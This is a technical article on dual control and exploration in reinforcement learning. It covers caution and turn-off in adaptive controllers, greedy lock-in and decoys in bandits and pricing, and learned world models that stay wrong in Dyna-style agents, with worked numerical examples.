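# Caution, probing and the turn-off phenomenon in exploring reinforcement learning agents

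## What do caution, probing and turn-off mean in control theory?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system, called an agent, can learn to make decisions by trying them out. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and the agent tries to learn one that collects as much reward as possible over time. The agent isn't told which actions are correct, and it receives rewards only for the actions it took.

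This restriction makes exploration a problem. The simplest setting is the bandit, named after the slot machine, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the result of the action it chose. For example, a clinic that gives every patient treatment A learns A's success rate precisely but learns nothing about treatment B's. Researchers score a strategy by its regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. If a strategy keeps losing the same amount per patient, its regret grows in proportion to time, which means it never learns. Under a good strategy, regret grows more and more slowly.

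The clinic faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, so the clinic couldn't predict with certainty whether the next patient will recover even if it knew the true success rate. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the success rate, and only this kind can be removed by collecting more data. A Bayesian agent represents its ignorance as a posterior, a probability distribution over possible worlds that it updates after each observation.

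A controller chooses inputs to a physical system, called the plant, to keep its state near a target. If the plant's parameters are unknown, every input both moves the state and produces a response that reveals something about the parameters. Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory in papers from 1960 and 1961 and named it dual control. In *Adaptive Control*, a lecture from Lund University, Åström (2020) describes dual control as "directing as well as investigating". Engineers call the investigating part probing.

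### A plant with one unknown number

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show most of what matters in a plant with a single state variable:

x' = ax + bu + noise

Here x is the present distance from the target, x' is the distance one step later, and u is the input. The coefficient a sets how much of the present distance carries over without any input, and the gain b sets how strongly the input moves the state and in which direction. The noise has mean zero and variance Q. For example, x could be how many degrees too warm a room is, and u the setting of an unlabelled valve that might heat or cool it. The controller measures x exactly and knows a, but its belief about b is a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². So s² measures the epistemic uncertainty and Q the aleatoric uncertainty. The cost of each step is x'² + Uu², where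 U sets the penalty on effort.

With b known, the best input for a single step would be −abx/(U + b²). The simplest response to not knowing b is to put the estimate m in its place:

u = −amx / (U + m²)

This is certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current best estimate were true. Many adaptive controllers in practical use work this way. Its weakness is that the formula does not contain s², so the controller applies the same input whether the estimate is a wild guess or a careful measurement.

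A cautious controller averages the cost over the whole belief before it chooses. The average cost of an input u is

(ax + mu)² + s²u² + Q + Uu²

and the second term contains all of the caution. Pushing through a gain of uncertain size makes the next state less predictable, and the cost of that spread grows with the square of the push. Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = −amx / (U + s² + m²)

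Uncertainty about the gain therefore works exactly like an extra penalty on effort. The noise variance Q drops out of the formula, so randomness in the plant does not make this controller more careful. When U is zero, the cautious input is the certainty-equivalent input multiplied by m²/(m² + s²), the form used in Ritschel's (2025) lecture course *Stochastic Adaptive Control* at the Technical University of Denmark.

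Learning happens after the input. The controller observes x', subtracts ax, and has bu + noise left over, which is a noisy measurement of b. Bayes' rule turns the old variance into a new one:

new s² = s²Q / (u²s² + Q)

Taking reciprocals of the same equation gives 1/(new s²) = 1/s² + u²/Q. Each step adds u²/Q to the precision of the belief, whatever the outcome. A large input provides a lot of information when the plant has little noise. If the input is zero, the controller observes only noise and s² doesn't change.

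Suppose a = 1, x = 1, U = 0, Q = 1 and m = 0.5. Doing nothing would give an average cost of 2 on the next step, 1 from the present error and 1 from the noise.

| Variance of belief before | Rule | Input u | Average cost of the step | Variance of belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Certainty equivalence | −2 | 17 | 0.24 |
| 4 | Caution | −0.12 | 1.94 | 3.79 |
| 100 | Certainty equivalence | −2 | 401 | 0.25 |
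| 100 | Caution | −0.005 | 2.00 | 99.75 |

The certainty-equivalent controller performs terribly on the task but learns the gain almost completely in one step. This learning is accidental, because its formula doesn't account for learning. The cautious controller avoids the poor performance, but it does barely better on the task than applying no input and learns barely more. Its input still minimizes the average cost of the next step.

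### Turn-off

When the controller repeats this choice, a large s² leads to a small input, a small input gives a poor measurement, and a poor measurement leaves s² large for the next round. This is called turn-off, a term that dates back at least to Wittenmark's 1971 report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. As Klenske and Hennig describe it, when s² goes to infinity, the cautious input goes to zero and the new variance approaches the old one, so the system neither acts nor learns, even when the state is far from its target.

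Learning stops completely only in the limit of infinite variance or when the estimate m is exactly zero, which makes the cautious input zero at any variance. Otherwise it continues, but slowly. With U = 0, a single cautious step can lower s² by at most a²m²x²/Q. In the example this ceiling is 0.25, and the step from a variance of 100 comes close to it. If x and m stayed fixed, the cautious controller would need nearly four hundred steps to bring the variance from 100 down to 4. But with a = 1 and almost no input, the state wanders. Because the ceiling grows with x², a state far enough from zero produces an input large enough to reduce the variance noticeably. For a gain that never changes, turn-off is therefore mostly a long delay with poor control.

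This changes if the gain drifts, shifting a little at random at each step, as it does in a plant that wears or fouls. The belief must then widen by a fixed amount at every step. If that amount is 0.25 or more in the example, no cautious step can make up for it while x stays at 1, and the uncertainty keeps rising. Good control makes this worse, because a state near its target needs almost no input, and so small an input provides almost no information about the gain. When a disturbance arrives, the controller's belief is out of date and very wide, so it responds with little input. The state moves away from its target until the inputs become informative, and the controller recovers. Once the state settles, the uncertainty begins to grow again, so turn-off can recur for as long as the plant runs.

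Ritschel likewise recommends the cautious controller for constant or nearly constant parameters and advises against it for time-varying systems in general. Sternby (1978), in *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator*, wrote that the cautious rule seems to work well in many cases but called the possibility of turn-off a serious drawback. For a plant like the one above, whose gain varies over time, Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, computed an approximate dual controller and reported that it did much better than both the certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers.

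### Why probing needs at least two steps

The cautious law is exactly optimal for a controller with one step left. Such a controller has no use for learning more about b, because there is no later input that the information could improve. The one-step cost therefore does not include the variance of b that remains after the last response. Every optimal controller, however long its horizon, is cautious on its final step but does not probe.

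With two steps to go the new variance does enter. Åström's lecture works out the average cost of the last step under the best possible input, for a = 1 and U = 0:

Q + x²s² / (m² + s²)

If the belief is precise, the fraction is near zero and the controller can cancel the whole error, leaving only noise. If s² is huge, the fraction is near x² and the final input does no better than doing nothing. The first input determines this s², so it can make the state worse immediately but reduce the error on the second step by making s² smaller. Probing is the part of the first input that this later reduction justifies.

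Whether an action can yield information depends on the plant. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, describes the classic case in which it cannot: a linear plant with known parameters, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. Only the state is uncertain, and the input does not affect how fast measurements reduce that uncertainty. Probing would therefore worsen control without yielding information, and certainty equivalence is exactly optimal. When an unknown gain multiplies the input, the input does affect how fast uncertainty shrinks. Tse also distinguishes feedback laws, which use all past measurements but do not account for future ones, from closed-loop laws, which include the statistics of future measurements in their plans. Any learning under a feedback law is accidental, whereas a closed-loop law can learn deliberately.

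Even with only two steps, the average cost has no closed form, because the second input depends on the updated belief, which depends on the first input and the random response to it. Klenske and Hennig estimated the average by sampling for a case with m = 1, s² = 10 and Q = 0.1. As a function of the first input, it had two minima, one on either side of zero, with a bump at zero. The best first input was therefore a small push in either direction to see what happened. For longer horizons, engineers have to solve the problem numerically on a grid of states and beliefs, which becomes impractically large with more than a few unknowns. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the dual law for a plant with one unknown constant and spent part of the paper on the numerical difficulties.

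### How often probing matters

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the approximate cost of a first input into three parts and plotted them for a two-period problem. The deterministic part, which ignores uncertainty, was lowest at an input of 2.53. The caution part rose steadily with the input, while the probing part fell steadily because larger inputs give a better estimate for the second period. The sum was lowest at 1.33, well below the certainty-equivalent value of 2.53, so caution outweighed probing. Simulation put the true optimum at 1.63, so the approximate solution was somewhat too cautious.

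They then compared several control rules on seven versions of the problem, with 10,000 simulated runs for each input. Two of the versions differ only in the mean of the controller's prior belief about the gain. In both, a constant outside push of 3.5 per period drives the state away from its target, and the prior variance of the gain is 0.5.

| Prior mean of the gain | Rule | First input | Average total cost |
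|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Certainty equivalence | 5.30 | 17.18 |
| −0.5 | Caution | 2.69 | 12.53 |
| −0.5 | Optimum | 2.46 | 12.50 |
| 0 | Certainty equivalence | 0 | 24.10 |
| 0 | Caution | 0 | 24.10 |
| 0 | Optimum | 1.67 | 17.60 |

With a prior mean of −0.5, the cautious rule performs about as well as the optimal one. It learns the gain by accident, because the outside push forces it to use sizeable inputs. The optimal first input is slightly smaller than the cautious one, so probing does not always mean using larger inputs. With a prior mean of zero, the controller does not know which way its input moves the state. The cautious rule applies no input in either period, and the state grows unchecked. The optimal controller still applies an input of 1.67, which by the update formula cuts the variance of the gain from 0.5 to about 0.06. This input raises the cost of the first period by about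 1.0 and lowers the cost of the second by about 7.5.

In six of the seven versions caution outweighed probing. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed the cautious rule's good performance partly to the short horizon, since two periods leave little time to use what a probe reveals. Their results are evidence that turn-off can hurt performance but is not the usual outcome, at least in small problems where ordinary operation produces some data without deliberate probing.

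Engineers use approximate methods when they cannot compute the optimal controller. Many of these methods start from a cautious controller and add some active probing (Wittenmark, 2002, *Adaptive dual control*). Ritschel lists the usual additions: a limit on how uncertain the estimate may become, a term in the cost that rewards a better estimate, or a test signal added to the input. A cruder method sets a minimum input size. According to Ritschel, this does not prevent turn-off but disturbs the plant when it happens. All of these methods require someone to choose a number, such as the minimum input size or the weight on the estimation term, and the one-step cost does not help in choosing it.

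### Two ways to choose zero

In reinforcement learning terms, the controller is the agent, the input is its action, the cost is a negative reward, and the belief about b is the agent's posterior. Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2024), in *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control*, identify Feldbaum's pairing of regulating and experimenting with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Klenske and Hennig go further and treat dual control and Bayesian reinforcement learning as the same idea. However, an AI agent that stops exploring has not necessarily turned off.

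When the prior mean is zero, certainty equivalence and caution both choose an input of exactly zero, but for unrelated reasons. Certainty equivalence treats the estimated gain of zero as the true gain, so any input would be wasted effort. Caution takes the full variance of 0.5 into account, and because the gain could be positive or negative, a nonzero input would only spread the outcomes.

A cautious controller takes its own uncertainty into account, and turn-off results from too much caution. Too little caution causes the control-theory counterpart of greedy lock-in, in which an agent always takes the action it currently rates best and so never gets the data that would correct a wrong rating. The two failures may look the same in a log of actions, but they need different repairs. In this example, replacing certainty equivalence with caution left the input at zero and the cost at 24.10. The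 input moved away from zero when the controller counted the value of the measurement to the second period.

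## Why can a greedy agent settle for good on the wrong action?

Suppose an agent has two actions. Each gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.7 for one action and 0.5 for the other. The agent does not know these probabilities. It tries each action once, and from then on it always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the better action gives 0 on its first try and the worse one gives 1. The worse action's average will then fall toward 0.5, but it can never reach 0, because it includes that first 1. The better action's average stays at 0, so the agent never tries it again.

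The agent loses 0.2 in expected reward in each round of such a run. Averaged over all runs, the regret is at least 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 per round for ever. The actual figure is higher, because the agent can get stuck in other ways. In another 15% of runs, both actions give a 0. If the agent breaks ties at random, it then picks at random until one action gives a reward, and stays with that action for good. The worse action gives a reward first with probability 0.5/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.42, so the total chance of lock-in is at least 21%.

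This is greedy lock-in rather than turn-off, because the agent acts in every round. Its estimate for the worse action converges to the correct value, 0.5. Only its estimate for the better action is wrong, and the agent has no sign of this because its rewards match its predictions.

### More starting data and small departures from greed

With ten samples of each action instead of one, the better action shows ten zeros with probability 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, and the trap above almost disappears. However, a less extreme unlucky start can also trap a greedy agent. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who arrive one after another, read every earlier review of two products and buy one of them. Each customer buys once and has no reason to experiment for the benefit of later customers, so together they behave like a single greedy agent. If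 each product starts with N reviews and the gap Δ between the two mean rewards is small compared with 1/√N, the chance that no later customer ever buys the better product is at least of order 1/√N. Going from 10 to 1,000 starting reviews lowers this bound only tenfold, provided the gap is still small enough. For larger gaps the bound also shrinks exponentially in NΔ², because the starting reviews then usually reveal the better product.

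The proof combines two independent events. First, the better product's starting average falls slightly below the worse product's true mean, which takes only ordinary sampling error. Second, the worse product's running average never drops below a threshold set between those two values. A running average converges to its true mean, so only early dips can cross the threshold, and the chance that no dip crosses it is at least of order 1/√N. When both events happen, the better product always has the lower average, so nobody buys it and its average never changes.

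This can happen even when customers aren't exactly greedy. In the same model, each customer may score a product anywhere in a confidence interval, within √(η/n) of the product's average, where n is the number of reviews and η sets the interval's width. This covers customers who are optimistic, pessimistic or swayed by recent reviews, and customers who choose partly at random. For any fixed η, the chance of permanent failure is at least e^(−O(η)), where O(η) means at most a constant times η, so regret still grows in proportion to the number of customers.

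The bound becomes weak only when η grows with the logarithm of the number of customers. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that takes the action whose interval has the highest upper end, uses intervals of this width, and its regret grows only logarithmically. Mild optimism makes lock-in rarer but does not eliminate it. Banihashem and colleagues obtained the same bound for pessimists of any degree as for unbiased customers, so pessimism does not help.

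A few optimists, customers who score products at the top of the interval, can make up for many other customers. If a fraction q of the customers are optimists, then for a given gap the total regret over T customers is at most of order T·e^(−Ω(η)) + η/q, where Ω also hides a constant. The optimists keep buying the neglected product until it has enough reviews, and everyone else acts on those reviews.

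Customers who buy several times have a reason of their own to experiment, but together they may still stop trying the better action. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) proves this in a model where each user sees all earlier results, plans m choices in the way that is best for her, and leaves. Each choice has a small cost, and she may skip it. The users could be, for example, people who try a few prompts on an AI system and share what worked. For every fixed m, with positive probability users try the better of two actions only a limited number of times, and average regret grows linearly.

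When each user makes m choices, users give up on an action for good once its record is so poor that even m − 1 successes in a row would not raise its estimated success rate above the alternative's. Suppose their belief about one action is equivalent to one success and four failures, an estimate of 1/5, while the other action's estimate is 1/2. For a user with two choices, one success would raise the lower estimate only to 2/6, so trying that action first could not change her second choice. A user with five choices could see four successes, which would raise it to 5/9, so she might find a trial worthwhile. With longer episodes, it therefore takes a worse start for users to give up on an action. The proven lower bound on the chance of failure shrinks exponentially in m, but how the actual chance depends on m is an open question.

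### Decoys

In all of these cases, the agent learns nothing about one action by trying the other. Often, though, an agent knows something that connects them. If the agent in the opening example knew that its two probabilities add up to 1.2, it could not stay stuck. As the worse action's average settled at 0.5, the agent would infer that the other action's probability is 0.7 and switch.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly which knowledge is enough to keep a greedy agent from settling for good on the wrong action. Their agent has K actions and a finite list of reward functions, each assigning a mean reward to every action. The true function f* is on the list, but the agent does not know which it is. After some warm-up data, the agent repeatedly finds the function on the list that best fits all its data by least squares and takes the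 action that this function rates highest.

Two definitions determine the outcome:

- A suboptimal action is **self-identifiable** if every function on the list that gives it the same mean reward as f* also rates it suboptimal. So an agent that learns exactly what the action pays can conclude that it is not the best one. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal actions are.
- A **decoy** is another function f_dec on the list, with best action a_dec, for which f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*), where a* is the truly best action. It is wrong about the world but right about the action it recommends.

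A problem is self-identifiable exactly when its true function has no decoy. In the opening example, the true function is (0.7, 0.5), and (0.4, 0.5) is a decoy. Both functions give the second action a mean of 0.5, but that action is best only in the decoy. Knowing that the probabilities add up to 1.2 rules out this decoy.

The theorem has two halves. If there is no decoy, the greedy agent's expected regret after t rounds is at most

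T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t)

whatever the warm-up data. T₀ is the number of warm-up rounds, and Γ is the smallest nonzero difference between f* and any other function at any action. If there is a decoy and the warm-up consists of one sample of each action, then with some probability p > 0 the agent takes a_dec in every later round for ever. Its expected regret is then at least

(t − T₀) · p · (f*(a*) − f*(a_dec))

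which grows in proportion to time.

To prove the first half, suppose the agent has taken a suboptimal action on the order of K·log t/Γ² times. The action's average observed reward is then very likely within Γ/2 of its true mean. Any function that gives the action a different mean is off by at least Γ, and over that many samples its squared error exceeds that of f*. So the best-fitting function must give the action its true mean. By self-identifiability, the action is suboptimal under that function, and the greedy agent won't take it again.

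The second half again requires two independent unlucky events. First, the single warm-up sample of every action other than a_dec must land within half a gap of the decoy's value for that action, with the gap now measured around the decoy. Second, the running average of a_dec must stay within half a gap of its true mean in every later round. The decoy then fits the data better than any other function, so the agent takes a_dec and gets new data only about the one action whose value the decoy has right.

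This argument gives a lower bound on p of e^(−O(K/Γ²)), with Γ taken around the decoy. For ten actions and a gap of 0.1, the exponent is of order 1,000, so the guaranteed probability is too small to matter in practice. One reason is that K − 1 noisy samples must each fall in a narrow window around a wrong value, and these probabilities multiply. The running average must also stay in a narrow window from the beginning, when it rests on very little data. The proof counts only these runs, and because an agent can get stuck in other ways, the actual chance can be far higher. In the two-action example it is above 20%. The theorem therefore establishes whether greed fails in the long run, but not how often an agent will fail. Slivkins and colleagues point out that larger guaranteed failure probabilities are known for only a few kinds of problem.

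A decoy can exist even when the agent knows how the rewards of all the actions are related. Suppose an action consists of setting two switches to +1 or −1, and the mean reward is 0.6 times the first setting plus 0.2 times the second. The best action is (+1, +1), with a mean reward of 0.8. An agent that has settled on (+1, −1) receives 0.4 on average. The weights 0.2 and −0.2 also predict 0.4 for that action, but they predict 0 for (+1, +1). The agent knows that rewards are linear, but repeating one action gives it only one equation for two unknown weights. Slivkins and colleagues used this construction, reversing the switch with the smallest weight in the best action, to show that almost all linear problems of this type have decoys.

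### How a price can confirm a wrong demand curve

Economists found the same problem in pricing. According to *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012), Rothschild treated pricing as a bandit problem in 1974, with each possible price as an action. McLennan later showed that a seller can stop learning before finding the true demand, even with a continuous range of prices. This is known as incomplete learning.

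Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units a day on average at price p. Its average revenue is p(10 − p), which is highest at a price of 5, where it earns 25 a day. The owner knows that demand is a straight line but estimates it as 15 − 3p. The best price under that estimate is 2.5, with predicted sales of 7.5. True average sales at 2.5 are also 7.5, so the owner sees no sign of the error and keeps charging 2.5, earning 18.75 a day instead of 25.

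The same mistake is possible at any price p₀ between 0 and 10 except 5. The line through the true sales at p₀ with slope −(10 − p₀)/p₀ is wrong, but its revenue peak is at p₀, so an owner who believes it will charge p₀ and see the sales it predicts. Sales at a single price give only one point on the demand line, and the owner needs two to find the slope.

The existence of a decoy does not prove that a seller will get stuck on it, because early sales at other prices would count against the wrong line. Den Boer and Zwart proved in 2014 that greedy pricing with linear demand fails with positive probability. Lai and Robbins had shown the same in 1982 for a control problem with a linear response. Banihashem and colleagues noted in their 2023 review of this work that these proofs start from one or two samples and establish only that the probability of failure is above zero.

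In a control problem, the target gives some protection against settling on a wrong input. If a wrong estimate leads the controller to such an input, the response misses the target, and the miss corrects the estimate. A limit on the input can remove this protection. Suppose the plant's average response to an input u is 2 + u, the target is 5, and inputs must lie between −4 and 4. The right input is 3. A controller that estimates the response as −6 − u calculates that it needs an input of −11, so it applies −4, the nearest input allowed. It predicts a response of −2, which is also the true average response to −4. The response is far from the target, but it agrees with the estimate and so does not correct it.

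A seller can also get stuck on the wrong price while still unsure about demand. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied a seller who knows that one of two demand models is true, observes only whether each customer buys, and updates the probabilities of the two models by Bayes' rule. A myopic seller charges the price with the highest expected revenue on the current sale. Suppose average sales per twenty customers at price p are either 10 − p or 18 − 3p, so the best prices under the two models are 5 and 3. A myopic seller who gives the first model a probability of 0.75 charges 4, where both models predict six sales. Each customer's decision is then equally likely under both models, so the probability stays at 0.75 for ever. If the second model is true, the seller earns an average of 24 per twenty customers instead of 27.

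In the published version of *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison and his co-authors call learning under the myopic policy passive. Like the cautious controller, the myopic Bayesian seller tracks its uncertainty but learns only by accident.

*Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) and *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) both study an electricity company that pays customers to cut their consumption and has to learn how they respond to the payment. In the 2017 simulations, a myopic company that set its prices by certainty equivalence quickly settled on a fixed price that was, on average, far from the best one, and its regret grew linearly. When the company added random perturbations to its prices, its estimates converged to the true values. Control engineers add test signals to a cautious controller's input for the same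 purpose.

### When greed works

Some problems make a greedy agent vary its actions enough that it doesn't need to explore. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's example, the cautious controller learned the gain because an outside push forced it to use large inputs. Similarly, a seller with limited stock who always charges the price that currently looks best will try many prices, because the best price depends on how much stock remains. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) credits den Boer and Zwart with showing in 2015 that a slightly modified certainty-equivalent policy learns under these conditions.

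That paper adds advertising to the seller's problem and finds a case that the protection doesn't cover. A bid of zero buys no advertising and makes clicks uninformative. Once the seller's estimates lead it to stop bidding, it learns nothing more about advertising, however much its prices vary. This resembles turn-off, but a pessimistic point estimate is enough to cause it, even without caution. The fix is simpler than in pricing, because a single positive bid provides information, whereas a seller stuck on one price has to move away from it deliberately.

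Variety can also come from the situations in which the agent acts. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a description of the situation before each choice, such as a patient's test results. In the linear version, each action has d features that change with the situation, and its mean reward is the sum of those features, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The d weights are the same for all actions. Slivkins and colleagues proved that there are no decoys if the features vary independently across actions and each action's possible feature lists span all d dimensions. Whatever policy the agent follows, it then sees rewards for d linearly independent feature lists. These give d equations, enough to determine every weight, so the agent can tell from its own data if its policy is wrong.

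Even slight variation around one typical situation is enough for a greedy agent to learn in the long run, but less variation means slower learning. Kannan, Bastani, Raghavan and their colleagues earlier studied features with random noise of standard deviation σ. In that setting, greedy regret over T rounds grows at most roughly as √T/σ, so halving σ doubles the bound.

The protection fails if the situations leave out a dimension. Suppose one action's reward depends only on a weight that affects no other action. The true weight is 1, but the agent estimates it as −1, with every other weight correct. The agent therefore never takes that action, and no other action can reveal the error. The agent also needs a model that generalizes widely. If it knows only that similar actions in similar situations give similar rewards (a Lipschitz condition), it can learn only about nearby cases from its data.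 The table gives Slivkins and colleagues' results for common types of problem, with quantities rounded to a finite grid.

| What the agent knows about mean rewards | Decoys | Greedy agent in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the action's features | In almost all instances | Fails |
| Quadratic in a single number, such as a price | In almost all instances | Fails |
| Similar actions pay similar amounts | In almost all instances | Fails |
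| Linear, with diverse situations | None | Succeeds |
| Linear, with a dimension missing from the situations | In some instances | Can fail |
| Similar actions in similar situations pay similar amounts | In almost all instances | Fails |

These results concern the long run, and they depend on the agent's model containing the truth. Experience on real data is more mixed. Slivkins and colleagues cite a large 2021 comparison by Bietti and co-authors in which exploration was needed in some settings, while the greedy algorithm did well in others.

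A greedy agent can also do well without any structure when there are very many good actions. Bayati and colleagues in 2020, and Jedor and colleagues in 2021, found sublinear regret in several such cases. In one, the mean rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the number of actions is much larger than the square root of the number of rounds, which means many more than 100 actions for 10,000 rounds. The agent drops an action when its average falls below another's, so it may well drop the best one after a few bad results. But with so many actions, several almost always give a reward, and each of these has a good chance of never having a bad enough run to be dropped. The agent still locks in, but on an action nearly as good as the best, so it loses little reward.

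When a problem has no decoys, the greedy algorithm succeeds mostly because the problem is easy. Slivkins and colleagues considered every algorithm that meets one mild condition: it never takes an action once the data have established, with high confidence, both the action's average reward and that it is not the best. All such algorithms have sublinear regret in a self-identifiable problem, because enough trials of any suboptimal action show that it is suboptimal.

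Slivkins and colleagues extended both halves of their theorem to a general setting that includes episodic reinforcement learning, where an action changes the situation the agent faces next. They assume a finite set of possible models of the environment and bounded ratios between the probabilities that different models assign to the same outcome. In this setting, a decoy is a wrong model that exactly predicts the distribution of rewards and observations that its own best policy produces in the real environment. An agent that learns a model of the environment's dynamics can therefore accurately predict the results of everything it does and still follow the wrong policy.

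## How can a learned world model go on being wrong?

A model-based agent learns a world model that predicts the results of its actions, and it uses those predictions to plan. *RENEW* (2026) writes this model as T̂(s′ | s, a), the estimated probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent fits the model to the transitions it has observed, typically by choosing the parameters that make those transitions most probable. The agent can then generate imagined sequences of states and improve its policy on them, so it needs much less real experience.

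The agent takes the actions that its model predicts are best, and the resulting transitions become the data for the next round of training. Training reduces errors only on the states and actions in that data, so the model's predictions can become exact along the agent's path and stay wrong elsewhere.

A learned model can stay wrong in the plant x′ = ax + bu + noise if the agent knows neither a nor b. Suppose both are really 1, the noise has variance 1, and the cost of each step is x² + u². The best policy is then about u = −0.62x, with a long-run average cost of 1.62 per step. But the agent estimates a as 0.8 and b as 0.6, and the best policy under those estimates is u = −0.5x. It predicts that the next state will average 0.8x − 0.3x = 0.5x. In the real plant the next state averages x − 0.5x, which is also 0.5x. Under this policy, the agent therefore predicts the average next state exactly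 from every state, and it also correctly predicts its average cost of 1.67.

The agent would expose the error if it departed from its policy. At x = 0, an input of 1 moves the real plant to 1 on average, while the model predicts 0.6. The agent doesn't observe this difference because its policy applies no input at x = 0.

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) gives the general form of this ambiguity. While an agent follows u = Kx, the plant (a − KΔ, b + Δ) behaves the same as the plant (a, b) for any number Δ, because the changes cancel in a + bK. With K = −0.5, Δ = −0.4 gives the wrong estimates above. These estimates are a decoy, but they do little harm. The estimate of b is 40% too low, but the agent's loss is only about 3% above the minimum.

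### A blocked path and a new shortcut

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested model-based agents in mazes that changed partway through. The agents used Dyna, his 1990 architecture, which updates a world model after each real step and then practises on steps generated by the model. In these experiments, they practised on ten generated steps for each real one. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, and it returned to the start after reaching the goal.

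Sutton compared three versions of Dyna. Dyna-AHC learns a policy and, separately, an estimate of how good each state is. Dyna-Q− learns a value for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest value. Dyna-Q+ does the same but adds a bonus for actions it has not tried for a long time.

| Change in the maze | When | Dyna-AHC | Dyna-Q− | Dyna-Q+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path closes, longer path opens | Step 1,000 | Almost no further reward in 2,000 steps | Finds the new path after about 800 steps | Finds the new path after about 800 steps |
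| Shortcut opens, long path stays open | Step 3,000 | Misses the shortcut | Misses the shortcut | Finds the shortcut |

The plain agent, Dyna-Q−, discovers that the path is blocked by walking into the barrier. Its model predicts a step forward, the agent stays where it is, and planning with the corrected model lowers the value of that route. When a shortcut opens, the model is also wrong, but only about a place the agent has no reason to visit. The model still has a barrier there, so more planning strengthens the agent's preference for the long path. The agent can therefore go on treating the world as worse than it is, because that error keeps it away from the evidence, whereas the opposite error draws it toward the evidence.

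An agent can encounter evidence that its world model is wrong and still fail to adapt. Dyna-AHC, for example, never recovered from the blocked path. From this, Sutton concluded only that Dyna-Q architectures seem easier to adapt to changing environments.

Occasional random actions are a poor way to correct a wrong model. Suppose an agent chooses at random among four directions on 10% of its steps, and the shortcut lies four steps off its usual route. Its current value estimates favor a different action at each of those steps, so it takes each one with probability 0.025. It takes all four in a row about four times in ten million attempts, and every extra step makes this forty times rarer.

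### Bonuses for neglected actions

Dyna-Q+ changes the reward that the agent uses when it updates the value Q of an action:

Q ← Q + β(r + κ√n + γV(s′) − Q)

Here r is the reward, V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state, γ discounts later rewards, and β sets how far each update moves Q. The new term is κ√n, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state in the real environment, and κ is a small constant.

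With κ = 0.001, the bonus is 0.01 after 100 steps, 0.1 after 10,000 and 1 after a million, which equals the reward for reaching the goal. If a neglected action looks worse than the usual one by 0.05, the agent tries it after 2,500 steps. If nothing has changed, n returns to zero and the wait starts again. Doubling the gap to 0.1 quadruples the wait to 10,000 steps.

Planning also adds up the bonuses along a route. Ignoring discounting, the total bonus for a detour of five neglected steps is 0.005√n, which exceeds 0.05 after 100 steps. The agent can therefore plan a whole detour to check on something, which independent random actions almost never produce.

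The square root makes sense if some feature of the world shifts by an independent random amount at every step. The variance of a belief that the agent doesn't update then grows in proportion to n, and its standard deviation in proportion to √n, so the bonus measures how out of date the belief is. A cautious controller whose gain drifts has the same growing variance but responds in the opposite way, making its input smaller.

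The bonus reduces reward when there is nothing new to find. Dyna-Q+ learned the original long route fastest, but it collected reward at a slightly lower rate during the 3,000 steps before the shortcut opened. Sutton expected it to end up behind Dyna-Q− in any maze that never changes. The right κ depends on how often the world changes, and he suggested using another learning process to adjust it.

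Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, derived exploration bonuses from the Bayesian balance between exploring and exploiting. Finding that balance exactly is generally intractable, so they used a certainty-equivalence approximation that Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller published in 1965. Dayan and Sejnowski's method models uncertainty about the world statistically and turns that uncertainty into exploration. They applied it to two-dimensional mazes with moveable barriers and compared its performance with Dyna's.

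Suppose that at each step a closed barrier opens with probability 0.001 and an open one closes with the same probability. If the agent last saw the barrier closed n steps ago, the probability that it is now open is 0.5(1 − 0.998ⁿ). This is 0.09 after 100 steps and 0.43 after 1,000, and it never exceeds 0.5. A model that stores only the last observation would keep this probability at zero.

Suppose the open barrier saves six steps on a trip, and finding it closed wastes four. If the agent considers only the present trip, it should check once the probability that the barrier is open passes 0.4, after about 800 steps. If it expects ten trips before the barrier closes again, finding it open saves sixty steps, so checking is worthwhile once the probability passes 1/16, after about 67 steps. An agent that plans one trip at a time waits too long even with a perfect statistical model because it ignores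 the benefit to later trips, just as a controller with one step left has no reason to probe. An exploration bonus can make the agent check sooner.

Kakade and Dayan (2002) called such bonuses fictitious quantities, added to rewards or values to ensure enough exploration in new or changing environments. Klenske and Hennig say bonuses can work well when a task restarts repeatedly with the same dynamics, but do not model how actions change later beliefs. This omission matters most in a single continuing run, where the agent can't count on returning to familiar states.

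### Where a little noise is enough

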